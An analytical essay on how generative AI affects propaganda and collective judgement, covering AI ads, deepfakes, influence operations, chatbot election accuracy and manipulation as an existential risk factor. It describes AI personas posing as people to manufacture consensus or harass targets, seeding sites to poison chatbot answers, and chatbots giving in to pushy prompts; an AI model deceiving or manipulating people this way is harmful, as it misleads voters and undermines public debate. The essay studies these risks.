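Generative tools have made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but there is little evidence so far that they have made it much more persuasive. Getting people to notice a message and trust its source is harder than producing it, and AI helps less with that. It may help more when a campaign joins existing conversations or plants material for chatbots to repeat. Convincing fakes can also do harm without fooling anyone, by giving people a reason to doubt real recordings.

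### Cheaper text and images

A campaign that once needed writers and designers can now produce many versions of a message for almost nothing. More messages then compete for the same limited attention, and some get past moderators who would have caught the original. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, makes this point in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Images can also exploit group identity. One advertisement in the 2026 US midterms showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. The picture could associate the candidate with the other party even if viewers did not believe the embrace had happened.

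AI-generated political advertisements were rare in 2024 but common by 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September. Final spending on them was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI.

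Spending totals measure what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, and AI does not make showing them cheaper. By October, the project had found 220 advertisements on which campaigns had spent $137 million, an average of more than $600,000 each.

Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that generative AI did not have the large effects people predicted for the 2024 elections, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. That seems right, but 2024 hardly tested AI advertising. Researchers found about $50,000 of spending on it in an American election cycle that cost more than $15 billion, though the $50,000 excludes fakes that people posted for free.

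The midterms were a better test. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. One victory in a good year for Democrats is weak evidence that deepfakes don't sway voters, since Talarico might have won by more without them. Experiments on ordinary advertising are more informative. Simon and Altay cite one in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If AI changes only how a campaign makes its advertisements, there is little reason to expect a much larger effect.

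### Convincing fake recordings

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. It exploits people's trust in recordings, which they usually treat as stronger evidence than someone's word.

In experiments, this advantage has been smaller than one might expect. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed 5,750 Americans a fabricated scandal involving a politician. Up to half found the deepfake video credible, but people were no more likely to believe it than the same story in a text headline or an audio clip. The video also made people feel no worse about the politician than the other versions did. These deepfakes predate current video generators, so newer ones might be more convincing.

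Propagandists have long had better tools than they use, which is one reason to doubt that the quality of propaganda matters much. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) notes that fact-checkers struggle more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. People also judge a recording by who shares it. Simon and Altay write that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary account.

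### Real recordings that people dismiss as fake

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery because good fakes exist. It can work even on people who reason carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician takes bribes. If a bribe-taker has a 50% chance of being caught on tape, and an innocent politician has a 1% chance of being convincingly faked, then a tape should make the voter about 93% sure of guilt. If forgeries become ten times as common, the same tape should make the voter only about 56% sure.

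Politicians could dismiss real recordings as fake before AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before realistic video generators were widely available. They argue that partisanship and existing trust in the politician matter more than whether the technology could have produced the recording.

The main experiments partly support the worry. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic mostly failed against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media.

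The result for video is reassuring, but it may not last. The study took place before ordinary people could generate realistic video in seconds, and the tactic should work better as viewers learn how easy it has become to fake video.

Chatbots are also unreliable for checking whether a recording is real. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

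After the midterms, experts suggested in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) that the real harm may have been deeper division and lost trust. That judgement is plausible but not based on measurement. Warnings about fakes could add to the distrust. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to doubt true news too much.

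### Many fake people who seem to agree

People often judge what is true or acceptable by what others around them appear to think. A crowd of invented people can exploit this habit, especially if they pose as members of the reader's group.

The best-known warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt in real time to how people respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting similar things at similar times, which a swarm could avoid.

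Their central claim is that swarms could manufacture consensus. Agents would introduce the same idea into many separate communities and like one another's posts, until it appeared that people who normally disagree had reached the same view independently. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose a reader thinks a local hospital is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each commenter has a 60% chance of being right. If five independent commenters call it unsafe, the reader should be about 88% sure that it is. If one person wrote all five comments, they provide no more evidence than a single comment, and the reader should be at most 60% sure.

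Discussions in small communities are the easiest to distort. Creating an apparent majority for a proposal takes 41 fake supporters in a discussion with 70 opponents and 30 supporters, but only five in a village forum with seven opponents and three supporters.

The paper is a warning and a set of proposals, and it does not report an experiment on a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posts from unknown sources. They acknowledge that Russia's Twitter operation in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They attribute some of the operation's limits to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI could remove. But cheaper posts would not have helped much if they had reached the same 1%, so a swarm would have to find new audiences as well as write more.

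By October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa. The study distinguishes swarms from networks of fake personas that people control centrally, and the known operations are closer to these networks.

### What spread and what did not

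The most successful operations that OpenAI has reported relied more on a few credible fronts than on a large crowd. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines respectively.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank with an invented leader called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The centre's local employees produced most of its published research themselves and apparently did not know whom they worked for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that the operators also had ChatGPT write updates for their bosses. Those updates discussed wages and hiring, which helped OpenAI conclude that the Russians controlled the centre.

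The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The table draws on *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

| What the operators did | How far it went |
|---|---|
| Russia: faked leaked documents and audio clips | Some claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |
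| Iran: placed articles under invented names | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, but often few reactions from readers |
| Iran: posted batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies |

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings reflect how far an operation spread into mainstream discussion, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

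One of the fake clips appeared in Bolivia during anti-government protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. A forgery like this can succeed without being especially realistic, because people have an urgent reason to pay attention and little time to check. The government's denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but it isn't evidence of how many people believed it.

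AI helped the Iranian operators get articles past editors. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher whom Ahmed quotes, said the articles "looked and felt and read authentic". The comments were the closest thing in either operation to the feared flood of synthetic opinion, but they achieved the least. OpenAI was struck by how closely the operations resembled complex ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

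This evidence covers only the operators OpenAI catches using its own products, and the best-hidden operations may be the most effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several companies' models at different stages. An operator who uses only downloadable models would leave OpenAI no record.

### Content written for chatbots

Propagandists can also write material for chatbots, which may learn from it in training or find it while searching the web for an answer. The user then gets the claim from a chatbot they trust and may never look at the website it came from.

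Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the articles are meant for the programs that collect text for language models. That is good evidence of what the operators want, but it doesn't show that they succeed. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots consistently rejected common election falsehoods, such as claims about rigged voting machines. Fact-checkers have written a great deal about those claims, so planted articles would have to compete with that work.

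Obscure subjects are probably more vulnerable, because a chatbot may find only a few pages about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes an innocent example. When voters asked about a race for the board of a transit district near Denver, chatbots seemed unable to answer. One candidate responded by getting himself and his opponents profiled on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race.

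A small industry now helps candidates influence what chatbots say about them. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built CampSight to track what chatbots say about candidates. The Center for Campaign Innovation, a right-leaning group, has studied which sources chatbots cite most. Consultants tell candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI companies use for training.

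This is ordinary publicity if the information is true and its source is clear. It becomes manipulation, like the use of fake accounts, when a network of duplicate sites hides the real source. Both can exploit the same gap in a chatbot's knowledge. Election offices could fill that gap with official information, but they lack the resources and the coordination with AI companies, according to research described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

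The audience is already large. In a survey by a foundation of American political consultants, which Xinhua reports, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. (Chatbots also make mistakes about elections that nobody has planted.)

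### Whether demand limits misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the main argument that generative tools matter less to propaganda than people fear. They reason that producing more misinformation will make it spread further only if people want more than they can already find, which doesn't seem to be the case. The internet is full of free falsehoods that almost nobody reads, and a small group of strongly motivated people consumes most of the rest. These people tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for stories that support what they already think, even if the stories are clumsy.

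They also argue that misinformation is too rare for better quality to matter much. If people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, doubling the appeal of misleading articles would only raise that to two for every 50. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

The argument fits much of the evidence, including the ignored Iranian comments and the 2016 Twitter operation. But outweighing reliable news is a very high standard for harm. A false rumour about the water supply can cause trouble in a city where nearly everything else people read is true. Simon, Altay and Mercier also say their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes a different situation in Mali, where gatekeeping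 is weak and many groups compete to shape the news.

Simon and Altay expect trusted outlets to act as a filter, and they argue that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy. The Iranian articles expose another weakness in this view, because Bogus Bylines relied on the reputation of real publications. But the outlets were small and medium-sized, and their readers mostly didn't react.

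#### Operations that aim at conversation

The argument from demand is weakest for operations that do not seek a mass audience. Someone who replies to a post already has the attention of the person who wrote it, so the main constraint is the labour of keeping up the conversation. At ten minutes per conversation, a person working eight hours can hold 48 a day, so a thousand a day would take 21 people. AI removes this limit on supply because software can hold a thousand conversations a day without those people.

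Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in 2023 that chatbots might pose as people, befriend users and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as entirely speculative. It is less speculative now that invented people were persuasive in the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, though the hidden arguments about basic income barely changed anyone's mind. The warning about swarms depends on several invented people who seem to agree being more persuasive than one, but both studies tested only one chatbot or persona at a time.

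An operation can also target one person who has an audience. In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and said the tactic appeared to be new. The influencer already has followers who want this content, so the operators don't have to build an audience. The effect of such encouragement is hard to measure because the influencer might have posted the same things anyway.

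Harassment is the clearest exception to the argument from demand, since people can receive abuse without wanting it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI personas could attack a journalist or politician, adapting to each reply and looking like a spontaneous public reaction. The target might withdraw from public life before a platform discovered that the critics were fake. Such an attack could succeed without reaching a wide audience or changing anyone's opinion.

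## Do these effects add up to worse collective judgement?

No study has shown that AI systems have made a whole society's judgement worse. Small effects can still do a lot of damage if they lead many people into the same mistake, but much less if people err in different directions. Most experiments don't measure which of these happens. Some uses of AI make people's beliefs more accurate, and those effects can also occur across many people.

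### Why shared mistakes do more damage

The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains why sharing matters. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right slightly more than half the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The theorem states that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, because individual errors fall on both sides and largely cancel, leaving the voters' slight tendency to be right.

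Take 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k) ≈ 0.84

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101.

Now suppose 10 of these voters copy one source, such as a chatbot, which is itself right 55% of the time. Each of the 10 is as accurate as before, but their votes now move together. When the source is right, the majority needs only 41 correct votes from the other 91 people. When it is wrong, the majority needs 51 from them:

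0.55 × P(at least 41 of 91) + 0.45 × P(at least 51 of 91) ≈ 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.46 ≈ 0.75

| Voters who copy the source | Majority right when the source is right | Majority right when the source is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84% |
| 10 | 98% | 46% | 75% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 0.3% | 55% |

When 30 people copy the same source, the group does no better than that source. The other 71 vote independently and favour the correct answer by only about seven votes on average, so the 30 copied votes almost always decide the result.

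Copying a better source can make a group more accurate, but only if the source is much better than the people copying it. With 30 copiers, the source would need to be right about 84% of the time just to leave the group as accurate as it was when everyone judged alone. If it were right 80% of the time, the group would be slightly less accurate than before, even though each of the 30 copiers would be far more accurate.

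The example assumes that there are only two answers, everyone is equally skilled, and copiers ignore their own judgement. It applies better to factual questions, such as whether a policy will reduce crime, than to choices between values, which may have no correct answer. If voters were right less than half the time, adding independent voters would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Real voters are not independent even without AI, since they share newspapers, friends and party leaders. If 30 people who used to copy one newspaper switch to copying an equally accurate chatbot, the group's accuracy doesn't change. The effect of AI therefore depends on what it replaces. Variety among sources also helps. Dividing the 30 copiers equally among three sources with independent errors would raise the majority's chance of being right from 55% to about 69%.

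### When opposing influences cancel

Suppose a campaign persuades 10 of the original 101 voters to choose the wrong answer whatever the evidence. The other 91 must then supply all 51 correct votes, which they manage only 46% of the time. If a rival campaign persuades another 10 to choose the right answer, the two blocks cancel, and the remaining 81 voters need only a majority among themselves:

P(at least 41 of 81 right) ≈ 0.82

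This is close to the original 84%, even though a fifth of the group has stopped weighing evidence. Persuasive chatbots may likewise have little net effect on an election if both sides use them equally well. But the two sides may not be equal. In the 2026 midterms, for example, Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements.

Opposing influences can also do harm even when they cancel out in the vote count. If sycophantic chatbots push left-leaning users further left and right-leaning users further right, average opinion may stay the same while fewer people remain open to new evidence, which makes mistakes harder to correct. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, calls this belief reinforcement. It distinguishes this from belief homogenisation, in which people who rely on similarly trained models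 come to express a narrower range of ideas, making shared mistakes more likely. The draft describes how these failures could occur but does not measure how much either has changed public opinion.

### How far people rely on the same AI answers

Chatbots could become a shared source like the one in the jury example. About a quarter of Americans use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026), but far fewer ask them about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October had done so for that year's elections. Another survey found that two in five had ever looked up election information with AI. That figure may be higher because some respondents counted AI summaries in search results.

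Bode and Groome describe research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that chatbot users asked factual political questions, such as when an election was, much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

Several teams tested the answers before the midterms. Kevin Greene of Princeton University, whose audit Bode and Groome also describe, asked about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten states. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that used common Google searches as prompts for seven platforms. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides for addresses in every US county.

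| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Greene | Most answers accurate about 92 to 95% of the time |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, questions in English | 12% outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% incomplete or unclear |
| Gardner, October sample | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate, including 5.9% that could mislead a voter |
| Schaul and Duncan | 48% named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one |

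The tests differ partly in difficulty. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies and expected answers to include every step a voter might need. The chatbots Schaul and Duncan tested had to match an address to a district, which is harder than finding a deadline.

Some of the errors came from a common source. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it had relied on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner has since fixed the mistake. Chatbots from different companies can repeat the same error if they draw on the same site, so using several may protect against errors less than it seems to.

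Error rates also varied by platform. In Gardner's October sample, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through its programming interface. The researchers said they had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. NPR reported this exchange in November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises it.

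To get a rough idea of the scale, suppose that each of the 8% who consulted chatbots asked one question about voting logistics:

0.08 × 0.059 ≈ 0.005

About one adult in 200 would then have received an answer that could mislead them. The true share is probably lower, because most of these people wanted information about candidates or issues. However, AI search summaries reach many more people. A wrong deadline can also stop someone from voting without changing their opinion. Random errors would mostly cancel out between the parties, but these errors are not entirely random. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones.

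Chatbots did better on contested claims. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked them leading questions based on false or misleading stories about election fraud, no model endorsed the story's claim more than 4% of the time. Someone who believes such a story would probably become more accurate by copying a chatbot's answers, even if that chatbot gets local deadlines wrong.

#### Advice on whom to vote for

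NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York to three invented voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five declined at first. After further prompts, such as a claim to be in a hurry, four gave both the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates based on the voters' stated preferences. None gave a list to the independent.

This was a small test, and its prompts pushed for an answer. Advice that follows each voter's own preferences is also unlikely to move everyone in the same direction. A chatbot would endanger collective judgement more if it matched voters to candidates using the same false claim about a candidate's position, because those voters would then base their choices on the same error.

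### Evidence from whole societies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, published by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues in 2023, is the broadest survey of the evidence, covering 496 articles. The articles were published between 2001 and 2021 and linked digital media to ten political variables, according to Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. Digital media were associated with more political participation and information consumption, often in autocracies and emerging democracies. They were also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, particularly in established democracies.

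The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that a 2025 replication applied the same method to studies up to March 2024 and reached similar conclusions. This makes it less likely that the original team miscounted or chose its studies badly. But much of the underlying evidence is still correlational, and more studies of the same kind don't solve that problem. Oswald says the urgent question is "What causes what?" The research also covers "digital media", a much wider category than ranked feeds.

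Some outcomes are hard to classify as good or bad. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) compared regions of 116 countries as mobile internet reached them. Approval of governments fell on average, but only where the internet was uncensored. Mobile internet also made people more aware of real corruption, and losing trust in a corrupt government is an improvement in judgement. In Europe, mobile internet raised the vote share of populist opposition parties, which may or may not be an improvement.

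Trends in polarisation fit poorly with the idea that feeds are its main cause. In the United States, hostility between the parties was already rising before ranked feeds existed. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in the other six, including Germany and Sweden, even though the internet spread in all twelve. An earlier study by the same economists found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet and social media least.

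These comparisons count against any theory in which feeds increase polarisation by roughly the same amount everywhere, but they can't show that feeds have no effect. Feeds may worsen hostility mainly in countries with two dominant parties or highly partisan television, and polarisation in Germany might have fallen further without them.

In their 2024 review, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues also find that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small, strongly motivated group. In the jury example, this would mean that only a few voters copy the bad source, and many of them would probably have reached the same answer without it. They still want platforms held responsible for exposure within that small group, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest. They note that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe.

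### What people know when they leave

The main experiments found that leaving feeds did not make people better informed, which it should have done if feeds mostly misinformed them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The group's knowledge of recent news fell by 0.19 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, but their views on policy also became less polarised.

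The larger deactivation experiments before the 2020 election had a more ambiguous result. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left knew less about general news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online. The first change would worsen collective judgement and the second would improve it, and it is unclear which matters more.

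A smaller experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina also found that people who left Facebook knew less about current events. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. The effect on their opinions seemed to depend on where they lived, perhaps because some had little contact with other groups except online. A feed that falls short of an ideal news source can therefore still be better than what a particular person would use instead.

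### Uses of AI that improve judgement

The same kind of AI conversation that can mislead people can also weaken their false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

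Most effects of chatbots on political opinions fade much faster. One possible reason this effect lasted is that a good rebuttal removes the specific evidence behind a belief. But the experiment used willing participants, and committed believers may never start such a conversation. Later work by Costello and another team found that a chatbot could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, so the benefit depends on the chatbot's instructions.

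Relying on one source can help voters. Stanford researchers built an AI guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election site, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas in 2024. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* found that people who used the guide chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than people who used their preferred source did. Guide users also reported less partisan animosity and a stronger intention to vote. But an error in Ballotpedia's data could reach everyone who used the guide.

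#### Finding common ground

AI can also help groups to deliberate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that works in several steps:

1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group.
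3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. Members criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The revised statements also reflected minority criticisms, so they did not simply repeat the majority's view.

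The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false claim that appealed to all its members. The method seems most useful for questions about values and compromises, which the jury theorem does not cover.

#### Checking facts with a crowd

Crowd-sourced fact-checking applies the logic of the jury theorem. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from their headlines and opening sentences. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in full. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. Political balance matters because members of one party may make the same errors.

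X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, tries to remove such shared errors mathematically. Its software fits a model to volunteers' ratings of each proposed note:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support. X displays a note only when the helpfulness term is high enough, which usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree with each other. AI can speed up the work without replacing human judges. In 2025, X began letting AI programs draft notes, while people continued to rate them.

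The main weakness of community notes is that they appear slowly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most sharing happens before the volunteers have agreed on a note.

### What experiments on individuals can show

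An experiment can show how much a system changes people's beliefs on average. In the jury example, average individual accuracy is 55% in all three groups in the table, but the majority's accuracy ranges from 55% to 84%, so a study that measured only average accuracy would find no difference between the groups. To detect the difference, researchers would have to check whether people who use the same system make the same mistakes.

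Averages can also hide serious effects on a minority. If a feed worsened the judgement of 5% of users by 0.5 SD and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be 0.025 SD. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that regulators who wait for the average to move will always act too late. The warning about averages is sound, but a small average effect is not evidence of a hidden large one, because it could equally reflect a small effect on everyone or no effect at all. Telling these apart requires detailed data over time, which platforms hold but seldom share.

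Estimating a country-wide effect from an experiment requires accounting for people's influence on one another, as well as for fading effects and counter-arguments. Friends could spread a chatbot's error or correct it in conversation, and journalists sometimes find mistakes before many people act on them, as the Post did in Georgia.

Even when people have accurate beliefs, collective decisions can suffer if institutions misunderstand what people want. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a public consultation in which every submission comes from a real person. Officials have tended to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter with AI in a minute, officials may misjudge how strongly the public feels, even if every letter is honest and nobody's beliefs have changed.

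## Could narrow systems cause a catastrophe through manipulation?

Narrow systems probably could not cause a catastrophe through manipulation alone. All the main arguments describe an indirect risk, in which manipulation by feeds or chatbots leaves societies less able to deal with something else, such as a pandemic, a war or more powerful AI. Experiments support the early steps of this reasoning, though the measured effects are small. The later steps, in which a more hostile or worse-informed public turns a manageable danger into a disaster, are mostly conjecture.

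Much of the debate uses two terms from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or something like a permanent dictatorship. An existential risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond, though it may not be an existential risk itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the example of a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

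A risk factor works by multiplication:

chance of catastrophe = chance of the danger × chance that the response fails

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation and a 10% chance that the response to it fails. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5%. If public distrust raises the chance of failure to 12%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.6%, which is a small absolute increase but a fifth more risk. The same distrust could also weaken the response to other dangers.

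### Persuasion tools before general AI

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) made an early version of the argument and labelled it speculation. His examples included better-tested propaganda, news feeds, persuasive chatbots, and "coaches" that advise one person on how to win over another. He argued that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, so these tools could become powerful before AI can do most other things.

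Kokotajlo expected these systems to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and collective judgement to decline moderately rather than the world to go mad. He worried that if people have only a limited time to make advanced AI safe, a society that reasons badly could lose its last chance to change the outcome without noticing, long before any disaster. He gave a 5% chance that this problem matters more than aligning AI with human goals.

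He later said the post's full title, a question about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", was a mistake. He still thought an ideology using AI to entrench itself could count as an unusual kind of takeover.

Kokotajlo also predicted that people would use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. This part of the argument has held up well, because nobody has to win the attention of people who choose to use the tools. Sycophantic chatbots already do something similar, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone doesn't unite people behind one cause. Kokotajlo had expected fewer and stronger ideologies, but he accepted a reader's suggestion that their number might stay the same while each became harder to leave.

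His claim that small improvements in persuasion matter is true only in some cases. Suppose each believer in an idea recruits one new believer before losing interest, so the idea neither grows nor shrinks. A tool that improves recruitment by 10% would multiply the idea's following by about 6.7 (1.1^20) after 20 rounds. If each believer had recruited only 0.8 others on average, the same tool would raise this to 0.88, and the following would still shrink to about 8% of its original size after 20 rounds. People promoting rival ideas may have the same tool.

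Mainstream researchers have since taken up the concern. Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026), several of whom ran persuasion experiments, list three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, people relying on machines to think for them, and feedback loops.

### Mass propaganda and "mind-hacking"

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished "AI propaganda", which uses weaker persuasion tools on many people, as a political campaign might, from "AI mind-hacking", which uses much stronger tools on a few chosen people. An interest group might use the latter to persuade or coerce a particular politician, for example. Ngo thought narrow AI would be well suited to manipulation because developers can collect plenty of human feedback on it, and because human psychology changes slowly enough for the data to stay useful.

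He expected propaganda to have a weaker effect on each person but to be harder to restrict. He thought the main danger was that it would stir up strong emotions and polarisation, which someone could use to justify extreme measures and establish a totalitarian government.

The 2026 experiments give this fear limited support. Chatbots out-argued champion debaters, but little of their effect remained after ten months, and covert arguments in everyday use barely changed opinions. The chatbots also mostly changed views on policy by supplying claims, whereas Ngo's scenario depends on anger and fear. The feed experiments come closer to his scenario. They changed hostility between parties slightly, but the six-month study of reranked feeds found no effect on support for partisan violence. No experiment could safely test whether propaganda helps an aspiring dictator during a real crisis.

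Ngo considered addiction a plausible public health problem but not a catastrophic threat. He argued that even if AI products became as addictive as heroin, many people would avoid them once the danger was well known, and tools such as website blockers would help. The evidence on overuse is broadly consistent with his view, although blockers may help less than he hoped when people stay on a platform because their friends are there.

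### From feeds to failed responses

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect today's recommender systems to existential risk through a series of causes. The table compares each step of their argument with the evidence.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement promotes angry and divisive posts | Audits of Twitter and X and an experiment on Bluesky support this |
| These posts make the public more hostile and less informed | Experiments find small effects on hostility, but people who left Facebook knew less about the news |
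| Politicians become less willing to compromise, and people lose trust in institutions | Trust has fallen in some places as internet access spread, while the effect on compromise is conjecture |
| Governments act too little on shared dangers, and people ignore public health advice | Examples from COVID-19 and climate change, but no experimental test |
| A danger that society could have contained destroys its long-term potential | Conjecture |

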